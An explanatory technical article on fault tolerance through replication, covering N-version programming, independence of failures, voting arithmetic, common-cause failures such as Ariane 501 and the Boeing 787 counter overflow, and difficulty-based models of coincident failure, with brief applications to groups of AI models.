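# Independent and shared failures in replicated systems: N-version programming, design diversity and agents built on one model

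## Replicas, voting and what independent faults means

Engineers use replication to build reliable systems out of components that sometimes fail. They run several components in parallel on the same job, give each the same input, and have the system act on the output that most produce. If one of three flight computers calculates the wrong position for a control surface, the other two outvote it and the aircraft keeps flying. Engineers first used the method in hardware and extended it to software in the 1970s. How much it helps depends on how often the components fail together.

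The parallel components are called replicas, whether they are identical copies or different implementations. The voter compares their outputs and picks one. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed the basic arrangement, in which three identical modules feed a voting circuit. They credited the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. Each module outputs a single binary digit, so three modules always yield a majority. Programs have richer outputs, so three programs can return three different answers, leaving the voter without a majority. The voter can also fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voting circuits too.

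A fault is a defect in a component, such as a burnt-out transistor or a wrong line of code. A failure is a wrong or missing output that the defect causes on some input. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the incorrect part of the system's internal state. A fault can cause an error, which leads to a failure only if it reaches the output. A fault that is not currently causing an error is dormant.

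Most software faults cause no failure on most runs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a program whose author typed one wrong index, so that a geometry routine received the wrong coordinate for one of its three points. The fault was present on every run, but the program passed two hundred acceptance tests. In a million further tests, the fault caused 1,297 failures, about one in 770 runs.

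N-version programming applies replication to software. Several people or teams each write a program separately from the same specification, because a copy of one program would repeat its mistakes. The programs, called versions, run in parallel, and the voter takes the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the method in 1978 as a software analogue of triplicated hardware. The early evidence was limited. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that Chen's trial had seven programs and 32 test inputs, and that groups of three versions failed on a tenth of the inputs on average.

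### Independence

Write A for the event that one version fails on an input, and B for the event that another version fails on the same input. The two failures are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If A and B are independent, learning that B has happened does not change the probability of A. For three versions to fail independently, the product rule must hold for each pair and for all three together.

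P(A) is the share of inputs on which the first version fails, with each input weighted by how often it comes up in use. The randomness is in which input arrives, since a finished program normally does the same thing every time it starts from the same state and gets the same input.

Suppose two versions each fail on 1,000 out of a million equally likely inputs. If their failures are independent, exactly one input makes both fail. If 50 inputs make both fail, each version is still 99.9% reliable, and testing either one alone would show nothing unusual. But coincident failures (two or more replicas failing on the same input, for whatever reason) are then fifty times as common as independence predicts.

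Two versions that never fail on the same input are better than independent, because a failure of one guarantees that the other is right. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes faults of this kind in a pair of reactor-protection programs. When these faults caused a failure, one program always output 1 and the other always output 0, so both could not be wrong on the same input.

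Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently, though people often assume they do. Knight and Leveson's student programmers were told not to discuss the work among themselves, but they could consult the same textbooks. Even programmers who have never met can make mistakes in the same part of a problem. Knight and Leveson suspected this before they ran their tests, and gave the handling of boundary conditions as an example of where it happens. Whether two programs fail on the same inputs has to be checked in the finished programs.

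Having different faults is not independence either, and here the confusion runs in both directions. Four of the students' programs contained the same mistake. They compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program in a million tests, yet it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. So a shared fault need not produce many shared failures. (Eight is still a lot by the standard of independence. With failure rates that low, the product rule predicts fewer than 0.3 such inputs in a million.)

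Conversely, versions with different faults can still fail together, which makes it hard to judge their independence by reading the code. In a NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, two versions had dissimilar faults in the module that decides which of an aircraft's motion sensors have broken. Almost any mistake in that module shows up when a sensor's status changes, so the two versions were likely to fail in bursts at the same time, for different reasons. Knight and Leveson also found that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of their programs caused failures on the same inputs. They replied to critics who counted identical faults that "independence is a statistical property and must be tested statistically".

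### The arithmetic for three replicas

Let three replicas each fail with probability p, independently. The voter loses its correct majority in two cases:

- Exactly two replicas fail. There are three ways to choose the pair, and each has probability p²(1 − p), which makes 3p²(1 − p).
- All three fail, with probability p³.

The total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.001 this is 0.000002998, so the voted group fails on about three inputs in a million, while one replica alone would fail on a thousand. Lyons and Vanderkulk give the same formula in terms of reliability. If each module works with probability R, the group works with probability 3R² − 2R³.

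| Failure probability of one replica | Failure probability of the majority | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 34 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000002998 | 334 times |

Voting helps more when the replicas are more reliable, and it lowers reliability when each replica fails more than half the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk give an example of the second case. A computer that has to run for as long as its mean time to failure has a 37% chance of doing so without failing. Triplicating the whole machine lowers that chance to 31%. Their solution was to divide the machine into 60 small modules, each very reliable over the same period, and triplicate each module separately. With perfect voters, this raises the chance to 95%.

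More replicas reduce the risk further. With five, the voter fails only when at least three replicas fail, which for p = 0.001 happens about once in a hundred million inputs. A majority voter fails when more than half of its versions do, so its failure probability scales with the square of a single version's when there are three versions and with the cube when there are five. Knight and Leveson describe a larger expected gain, with a failure probability proportional to the Nth power of a single version's, but that exponent applies to all N versions failing at once.

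Every p² in this calculation comes from the product rule, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the majority's failure probability can be anything from zero, if no two versions ever fail on the same input, to 1.5p, if every input that defeats one version also defeats exactly one other. At that upper end, the voted group is less reliable than a single version. If all three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, the majority fails with probability p, as one version would. Even if only 50 of each version's 1,000 failures per million inputs are common to all three and the rest are independent, the majority fails on about 53 inputs in a million, more than seventeen times the figure in the table.

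### The argument for N-version programming

The case for the method, as its proponents put it in the 1980s, comes down to four steps:

1. Separate teams make different mistakes.
2. Different mistakes show on different inputs.
3. So the versions fail independently.
4. So voting multiplies reliability, as it does in the three-replica calculation.

In a passage that Knight and Leveson quote, Avižienis wrote that the method's effectiveness depended on the "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming efforts would make similar errors unlikely at the same point in two or more versions. Elsewhere he hypothesised that separately written versions were unlikely to contain the same errors, "i.e., that errors in their results are uncorrelated". With that "i.e." he moves directly from step 1 to step 3, but the cosine and sensor faults show that these are separate claims.

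Step 2 is also ambiguous. If it means that different mistakes never cause failures on the same input, then coincident failures are impossible, which is a stronger claim than independence. If it means that the inputs that expose one mistake are unrelated to those that expose another, then step 3 follows, but step 2 merely restates independence and needs evidence.

Independence can also be read in a weaker sense. Torres-Pomales (2000), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial, gives the assumption behind all multi-version techniques as "software built differently should fail differently", so that when one version fails, at least one other should still produce an acceptable output. Bishop likewise distinguishes the idea that separate development produces diverse faults, and so fewer coincident failures, from the "much stronger assumption" that the probability of a joint failure is the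 product of the individual failure probabilities. Step 4 needs the stronger assumption. If only the weaker one holds, voting has some value, but nobody can calculate how much from the failure rates of the single versions.

The difference mattered because people planned to rely on the gain. According to the table, three careless versions that each fail once in a hundred inputs fail as a group about three times in ten thousand, which beats a single careful program that fails once in a thousand. On this basis, Avižienis suggested that versions which had skipped verification and validation testing might be combined into highly reliable software at lower cost. Knight and Leveson cite a further proposal to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. They also point out that engineers relied on the same assumption in testing, when they ran two versions on large numbers of inputs and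 took the output to be correct wherever the two agreed. Such a test misses any error where both versions give the same wrong output. In their own experiment, Knight and Leveson tested step 3 statistically on 27 programs and rejected it.

### Worn parts and wrong designs

The four steps fit the hardware that inspired them better than they fit software. Lyons and Vanderkulk were concerned with components that break permanently in service. When such a part breaks depends largely on its own material and history, so a transistor failure in one module has no particular reason to coincide with one in the next. The product rule may therefore be nearly correct even if the modules are exact copies. Lyons and Vanderkulk still listed independence as an assumption, and shared surroundings can make it false. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected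 all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Every copy of a program contains the same design faults. A particular input or sequence of inputs usually triggers such a fault, and replicas are deliberately given the same inputs. When the triggering input arrives, three identical copies return the same wrong answer, and the vote is unanimous. Avižienis and colleagues therefore treat identical replicas as suitable for physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. For reproducible design faults, they call for separate designs and implementations, which is known as design diversity. The exception is elusive design faults, whose triggering conditions are hard to reproduce. For these, it has proved adequate to return to an earlier saved state and run the same program again.

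Replicas that exchange messages over a network can do more harm than giving a bad value to a single voter, because a faulty replica can send conflicting messages to different parts of the system. This is an example of a Byzantine fault, which leaves a replica free to behave arbitrarily. The term goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Protocols that tolerate these faults have a fault limit f, the largest number of faulty replicas for which they still guarantee correct behaviour. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) needs at least 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently and name N-version programming as one way to achieve this.

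## Common-cause failure and how dependence is measured

A common-cause failure, or common-mode failure, occurs when several replicas fail because of one shared cause. In lecture slides on safety assessment, Zio (2025) lists three such causes: extreme environmental conditions, the failure of hardware that several systems depend on, and human error in operation or maintenance. Zio's example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant.

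In software, the shared cause is often a fault that every copy of a program contains. Separately written programs can also have a common cause, because their programmers work from the same specification. *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures* (Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a specification with the wrong trip temperature for a reactor's cooling system. Three teams that follow it faithfully will write three different programs that all trip at the wrong temperature.

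Voas and colleagues define common-mode failure more narrowly, as two or more versions giving the same wrong output on the same input. The distinction matters for voting because matching wrong outputs can win the vote, while differing ones at least show that something has gone wrong.

### Coincidences, cascades and attacks

Replicas that fail independently still sometimes fail together, so a single joint failure does not prove a common cause. Investigators have to find the cause, or measure how often the replicas fail together and compare that rate with the product of their individual failure rates, which is the rate expected if failures are independent. Even a much higher rate does not identify the cause, because the replicas may share a fault or some inputs may be harder for every programmer.

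In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Zio describes components that share a load. When one fails, the others carry more and become more likely to fail, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. A cascade can be distinguished from a common-cause failure by whether the second component would have failed even if the first had kept working, which is probably not the case in a cascade but is in a common-cause failure.

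An attacker can also compromise replicas one at a time, using a stolen password for one and an unpatched bug for another. The attacker is a shared cause in a loose sense, but the replicas need not share a weakness. Each break-in takes separate work, and the defenders may repair one replica before the attacker reaches the next. If every replica runs the same vulnerable program, one exploit compromises them all, and the result is a common-cause failure in the full sense. Failure rates describe both kinds of attack poorly, because an attacker chooses when to strike and can wait until they control enough replicas.

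### The loss of Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence and at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movements.

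These inertial reference systems had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a backup. If the active unit failed, the rocket's main computer would switch to the backup. The engineers were relying on a spare here and not on a vote, but the spare helps only if it still works when the active unit fails. According to Lions, the failure unfolded as follows:

1. Both units were still running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. After lift-off the routine served no purpose, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.
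2. The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 flew a different early trajectory from Ariane 4, with considerably higher horizontal velocities, so the value grew much larger than expected.
3. The software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value did not fit, and the conversion raised an error.
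4. The specification required a unit to report any such error and then shut down its processor. The backup shut down first. The active unit did the same in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It processed a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as if it were flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. Aerodynamic loads then began to break up the rocket, which triggered its self-destruct system.

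The order of the shutdowns rules out a cascade. The backup failed first, so it cannot have failed from taking over the active unit's work. Both units had the same fault and were on the same trajectory, so a third copy would have shut down too.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%, and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. A ground test with simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the problem.

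The shutdown rule was reasonable for a random hardware failure, where a broken unit should shut down so that a healthy one can take over. Lions attributed it to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". Under a design fault, the same rule switched off two healthy units because of an error in a calculation that was no longer needed. The units could instead have continued to send their best estimates. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), recommends this for every sensor on the rocket. The corrective measures in ESA's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detected a fault. They did not include separately written software for the backup unit.

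### Four counters on one aircraft

Boeing found a similar weakness in its 787 airliner before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. (A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about that long.) The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in the Federal Register (2015) that if the four units serving the engine-mounted generators had started at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight.

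Boeing discovered this in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which kept the counters from reaching their limit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software in all six control units on each aircraft.

The four units would fail together only if they shared the fault and their counters were in step. Had they started a week apart, their counters would have overflowed a week apart, and the crew would have lost one generator at a time. Ariane's two units were in step because they were on the same flight and ran the same routine. Replicas that do the same job usually go through the same states at about the same time, so a fault that depends on elapsed time or accumulated data tends to show up in all of them together.

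### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to include common causes in their arithmetic. The beta-factor model, which dates from 1975, divides each replica's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β of the failures comes from causes that hit all the replicas at once. The remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one replica only, and these failures are independent. A voted group of three fails if the common cause strikes, or if at least two replicas fail separately:

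P(majority fails) ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

If each replica fails with probability p = 0.001 and a tenth of its failures are shared (β = 0.1), the common cause contributes 0.0001 to the triplicated system's failure probability. Separate failures contribute 3 × 0.0009², or about 0.0000024. The system therefore fails on about 102 inputs in a million, compared with three in a million if all failures were independent. Adding replicas reduces only the contribution from separate failures, which is already the smaller of the two.

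| Replicas voting | Failures per million, β = 0 | Failures per million, β = 0.01 | Failures per million, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 102.4 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 100.0 |

However many replicas vote, the system's failure probability cannot fall below βp, so redundancy can make it at most 1/β times lower than a single replica's. At β = 0.1 the limit is ten, and three replicas nearly reach it. Going from three replicas to five prevents about two failures per million inputs, while halving β to 0.05 prevents about fifty.

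Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at a tenth of all failures. Jones concludes that when the failure probability is low and common causes are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones recommends reducing common-cause failures instead by using components of different technology from different manufacturers, physically separating and shielding them, and avoiding shared control, power supply or location.

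The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every replica, but a real one may disable only two of three. Engineers have developed models with more parameters for such cases. An average β can also hide the causes that matter most. If nine tenths of a unit's failures come from worn parts and one tenth from reproducible software errors, identical units have a β of about 0.1 overall but a β of 1 for the software errors alone.

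### Correlation and the effective number of votes

The beta-factor model starts from an assumed cause. Statisticians can also measure dependence directly from test results, without knowing what produced it. For each replica, record a 1 on every input where it fails and a 0 where it works. If two replicas each fail with probability p, the correlation between these failure indicators is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

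The correlation ρ is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when replicas always fail together. It is hard to interpret without the failure rate, because a small correlation can mean a large increase in risk when failures are rare. If two versions each fail with probability 0.001 and fail together fifty times as often as independence predicts, their correlation is only 0.05. If each failed half the time, the same correlation would raise the joint failure rate only from 25% to 26.25%.

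For a group of n replicas, consider the share that fail on a given input. On average it is p, but it varies from one input to the next. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average vote:

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

As the group grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ = 0, but levels off at ρp(1 − p) if ρ is positive, because averaging removes only the variation specific to each replica.

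The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, three replicas count as 2.5 votes and nine count as 5. However large the group, it never counts as more than 1/ρ votes, which is 10 in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to a panel of nine AI models, which count as about 2.2 votes.

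The formula assumes that all pairs have roughly the same correlation, and it can be badly wrong when they do not. Suppose that two of three voters are copies of one program and the third fails independently. The average pairwise correlation is one third, which gives 1.8 effective votes. But the two copies always agree and so win every vote, which makes the group exactly as reliable as one program. Kohli also checks the result by dividing n by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a method that does not require equal correlations. In this example it gives 1.5, which is closer to the true value of one but still too high.

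Even with equal correlations, the effective number of votes describes variance, which is a poor guide to rare failures. In the beta-factor example with p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the correlation between any two replicas is almost exactly 0.1, so the formula gives the three replicas 2.5 effective votes. Yet their majority fails 34 times as often as the majority of three independent replicas.

### The same pairs with different joint risks

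Pairwise correlations have a deeper limitation: even if testers knew every one of them exactly, they could not work out how often three replicas fail together. Take replicas A, B and C, each of which fails half the time. Let A and B fail independently of each other, like two fair coins, and let C behave in one of three ways:

- C fails when exactly one of A and B fails.
- C fails independently of both.
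- C fails when A and B do the same thing, whether both fail or both work.

The table gives the probability of each outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output.

| A, B, C | C fails when exactly one of A and B fails | C fails independently | C fails when A and B do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
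| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **All three fail** | **0** | **1/8** | **1/4** |
| **Majority fails** | **3/4** | **1/2** | **1/4** |

In every column, each replica fails with probability 1/2 and each pair fails together with probability 1/4, as the product rule requires, so all pairwise correlations are zero and the effective number of votes is three. Testing one pair at a time would show no difference between the columns. But the majority is wrong three quarters of the time in one column and one quarter of the time in another.

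The majority does best where all three replicas fail together most often. This looks odd at first, but each replica's failure rate is fixed, so there are 1.5 failures per input on average wherever they fall. A majority needs only two failures to go wrong, and a third failure on the same input does no further damage. When failures come in threes or singly, fewer inputs have two or more. For any three replicas,

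P(majority fails) = (sum of the three pairwise joint failure probabilities) − 2 × P(all three fail),

because adding up the pairs counts an input where all three fail three times instead of once.

When failures are rare, pairwise data narrow the range more usefully. Suppose each pair among three versions fails together on 50 inputs in a million. If these are the same 50 inputs for every pair, the majority fails on 50 in a million. If no input makes all three fail, the majority fails on 150 in a million. The pairwise rates fix the majority's failure rate to within a factor of three, but the rate at which all three fail could be anything from zero to 50 in a million.

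Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the two outer columns of the table in a proof about groups of AI models, and treats the underlying mathematics as classical. Chen also shows that the problem gets worse as the group grows. If every model gets a certain set of questions wrong and the models otherwise err independently, much as in the beta-factor model, the rate at which they all fail can never drop below that set's share of the questions. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, fitted to the same error rates and pairwise correlations gives the correct joint failure rate for two models. As more models are added, its predicted rate falls towards zero, so it underestimates the true rate by an ever larger factor.

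### The all-fail ceiling

Some systems need only one working member, not a majority. A pair like Ariane's needs one working unit, and a service that forwards each question to one of several AI models needs only one of them to be right, provided it picks that one. The relevant measure for these systems is the all-fail rate, the share of inputs on which every member fails. A rule that picks one member's answer is wrong whenever all members are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-fail rate.

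The principle is older than language models, as Chen acknowledges. It applies to any rule that chooses among the members' answers, including majority votes, weighted votes, and schemes that query a cheap model first and a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. It also limits what a group can gain over its best member. If the best member is wrong on 8% of inputs and all members are wrong together on 5%, no such rule can improve on the best member by more than three percentage points.

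A majority vote may fall far short of the ceiling set by a perfect selector, which is right whenever at least one replica is right. If C fails when exactly one of A and B fails, the three replicas never all fail, so a perfect selector would always be right, while the majority is wrong three quarters of the time. If C fails when A and B both fail or both succeed, the ceiling is 75% and the majority reaches it. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better selector could close part of such a gap for AI agents. Their method compares the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverges. On questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it picked the right answer in 65% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and in 82% on a set of competition problems.

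A rule that constructs a new answer can exceed the ceiling. If one altimeter reads 50 metres too high and another 50 metres too low, their average is correct although both are wrong. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but an error common to all the instruments remains in the average.

Pairwise figures cannot determine the all-fail rate, so testers have to count the inputs on which every member fails. This takes many tests if the members are reliable. If 300 representative inputs produce no such case, the all-fail rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000, the shared failure rate in the beta-factor example, takes about 30,000 tests with no joint failures.

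## Difficulty: why separately written programs fail together

When two programs fail together because they contain the same code or follow the same wrong specification, the cause is easy to find. Joint failures are harder to explain when the programmers worked apart, followed a correct specification, and made different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains them by supposing that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer to handle correctly. In this model, even versions developed in complete isolation fail together more often, on average, than the product rule predicts.

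### The difficulty function

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both the input that arrives and the program that gets written are random. Given the same specification, a team might produce any of many programs, some correct and some not, depending on who is on the team and what they overlook. Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from this population of possible programs. Two versions are developed independently if they are separate draws, so that knowing which program one team wrote gives no information about which program the other wrote.

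For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate it with a development process that can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If only the programs with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 fail on some input, that input's difficulty is 0.6. Difficulty depends on the process as well as the input, so if the company hires different people or changes the programming language, the four probabilities and the difficulties change.

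The main result takes four steps:

1. A randomly drawn version fails on a randomly arriving input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs, each weighted by how often it comes up.
2. Fix an input x and draw two versions independently. Both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Now let the input vary. Both versions fail with probability E[θ²].
4. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Therefore E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

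The product rule predicts only the E[θ]² term, so Var(θ) is the error in its prediction. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur. Versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard, so anyone who multiplies their failure rates is assuming equal difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

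The versions are independent on every input but dependent overall, which Eckhardt and Lee illustrate with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, which raises the chance of a tail on the other.

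In the same way, if one version has just failed, the input is probably a hard one. The probability that the other version fails too is then

E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

Whether failures are independent depends on how much the difficulty varies from input to input, not on its average.

### Voting when a few inputs are hard

Suppose that 1% of inputs have difficulty 0.1 and the rest have difficulty 0. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the probability if their failures were independent. If one version fails on an input, the other has a one in ten chance of failing on it too.

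For three versions, the majority formula applies to the hard inputs alone, with θ in place of p. On a hard input the majority fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Only 1% of inputs are hard, so the overall failure probability is 0.00028, against 0.000003 under independence. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of 3.6, rather than the 334 expected under independence. Independent replicas that each fail one time in ten would improve by the same factor of 3.6, because these versions fail at that rate on hard inputs and never fail on the others.

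If the hard 1% of inputs instead have difficulty 0.6, one version fails with probability 0.006, and at least two of three versions fail with probability 0.01 × (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³) = 0.00648. The table gives failures per million inputs for both cases, alongside the figures an engineer would calculate from the same single-version failure rate by assuming independence.

| Versions voting | 1% of inputs at θ = 0.1 | Same version failure rate, independent | 1% of inputs at θ = 0.6 | Same version failure rate, independent |
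|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 280 | 3.0 | 6,480 | 108 |
| 5 | 86 | 0.01 | 6,826 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 27 | 0.00003 | 7,102 | 0.04 |
| Very many | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

With θ = 0.6, most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, so voting makes failure on those inputs more likely, and each added pair of versions increases it further. In the limit, the system fails on every hard input. A single version's overall failure rate doesn't reveal this problem, since a program that is right 99.4% of the time looks like a good candidate for voting.

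Eckhardt and Lee thought a case like this was perhaps highly unlikely. They proved that if no input has a difficulty above 0.5, a voted group is on average at least as reliable as a single version. If some inputs do exceed 0.5, the group's failure probability approaches the share of such inputs as versions are added, with inputs at exactly 0.5 counting half. A smaller group may fail less often than this limit, so there can be a best number of versions. In one of their examples, the failure probability falls until there are seven versions and then rises, because by then voting has removed most of the failures on the easier inputs and further versions mainly add failures on the hardest ones.

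They had no measurements of θ, so they also tried a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. An average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Using five versions lowers the failure probability about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent it would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

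The beta-factor model is a special case of this one, in which a few inputs have difficulty 1 and all the others share one low difficulty. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, its pairwise correlation is about 0.1, almost the same as in the example with θ = 0.1. But a majority of three versions fails on 102 inputs in a million under the beta-factor model, compared with 280 in that example. With seven versions, the figures are 100 and 27, because adding versions makes a majority failure less likely on inputs with difficulty 0.1, while every version still fails on inputs with difficulty 1. An engineer deciding whether to pay for more versions would need to know which kind of difficulty the system has, and this cannot be determined from the pairwise correlation.

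### Two development processes

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. If one team has to use a different language or algorithm, an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. Let process A have difficulty function θA and process B have θB. On a fixed input x, a version from each process both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so over all inputs

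P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If A and B are the same process, the covariance becomes Var(θ) and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. The theoretical case for forced diversity is that a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

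The formula also shows that when failures are rare, forced diversity is useful mainly because it makes a large positive covariance smaller. Suppose 1% of inputs have difficulty 0.1 for each process and the rest have difficulty zero. If the hard inputs are the same for both processes, both versions fail on 100 inputs in a million. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 50. Independent failures would coincide on one input in a million, and the processes reach that figure only when 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. A smaller overlap would do better than independence, but by at most one input in a million.

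Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from a study of deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Even that result took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, far more than any real project would write.

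Whether to mix processes also depends on how good each one is. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, considers a manager who needs a pair of versions and cannot tell which process is better. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

P(an A and a B both fail) ≤ ½ P(two As both fail) + ½ P(two Bs both fail).

A mixed pair is therefore at least as reliable, on average, as a pair written using one process chosen by coin toss. If two As are as reliable as two Bs, the mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. But if A is better than B on every input, two As are more reliable than the mixed pair, because forcing diversity only replaces an A with a worse version.

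Littlewood and colleagues make a stronger claim, that two processes always beat one if the reliability of the single versions stays the same. As stated, this is not quite right. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, with difficulties 0.1 and 0.3 for process A and 0 and 0.4 for process B. Versions from both processes fail with probability 0.2. Two As fail together with probability 0.05, but an A and a B do so with probability 0.06. The same input is the harder one for both processes, and B's difficulty varies more. (Two Bs would be worse still, at 0.08.)

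For majority voting there is no simple rule at all, and forced diversity can do harm even when the processes are equally good. Take three kinds of input, each making up 0.1% of the total, and three processes:

- Every A program fails on kinds 1 and 2.
- Every B program fails on kinds 2 and 3.
- Every C program fails on kinds 1 and 3.

Each version fails on 0.2% of inputs, and so does a majority vote among three versions from process A. With one version from each process, each of the three kinds of input makes two of the three versions fail, so the majority fails on 0.3%. The same mixed group would never fail if the system needed only one correct version. For such systems, Littlewood and Miller did find that it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the processes, other things being equal. Five versions from three processes should be split two, two and one rather than three,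 one and one.

### Averages and particular programs

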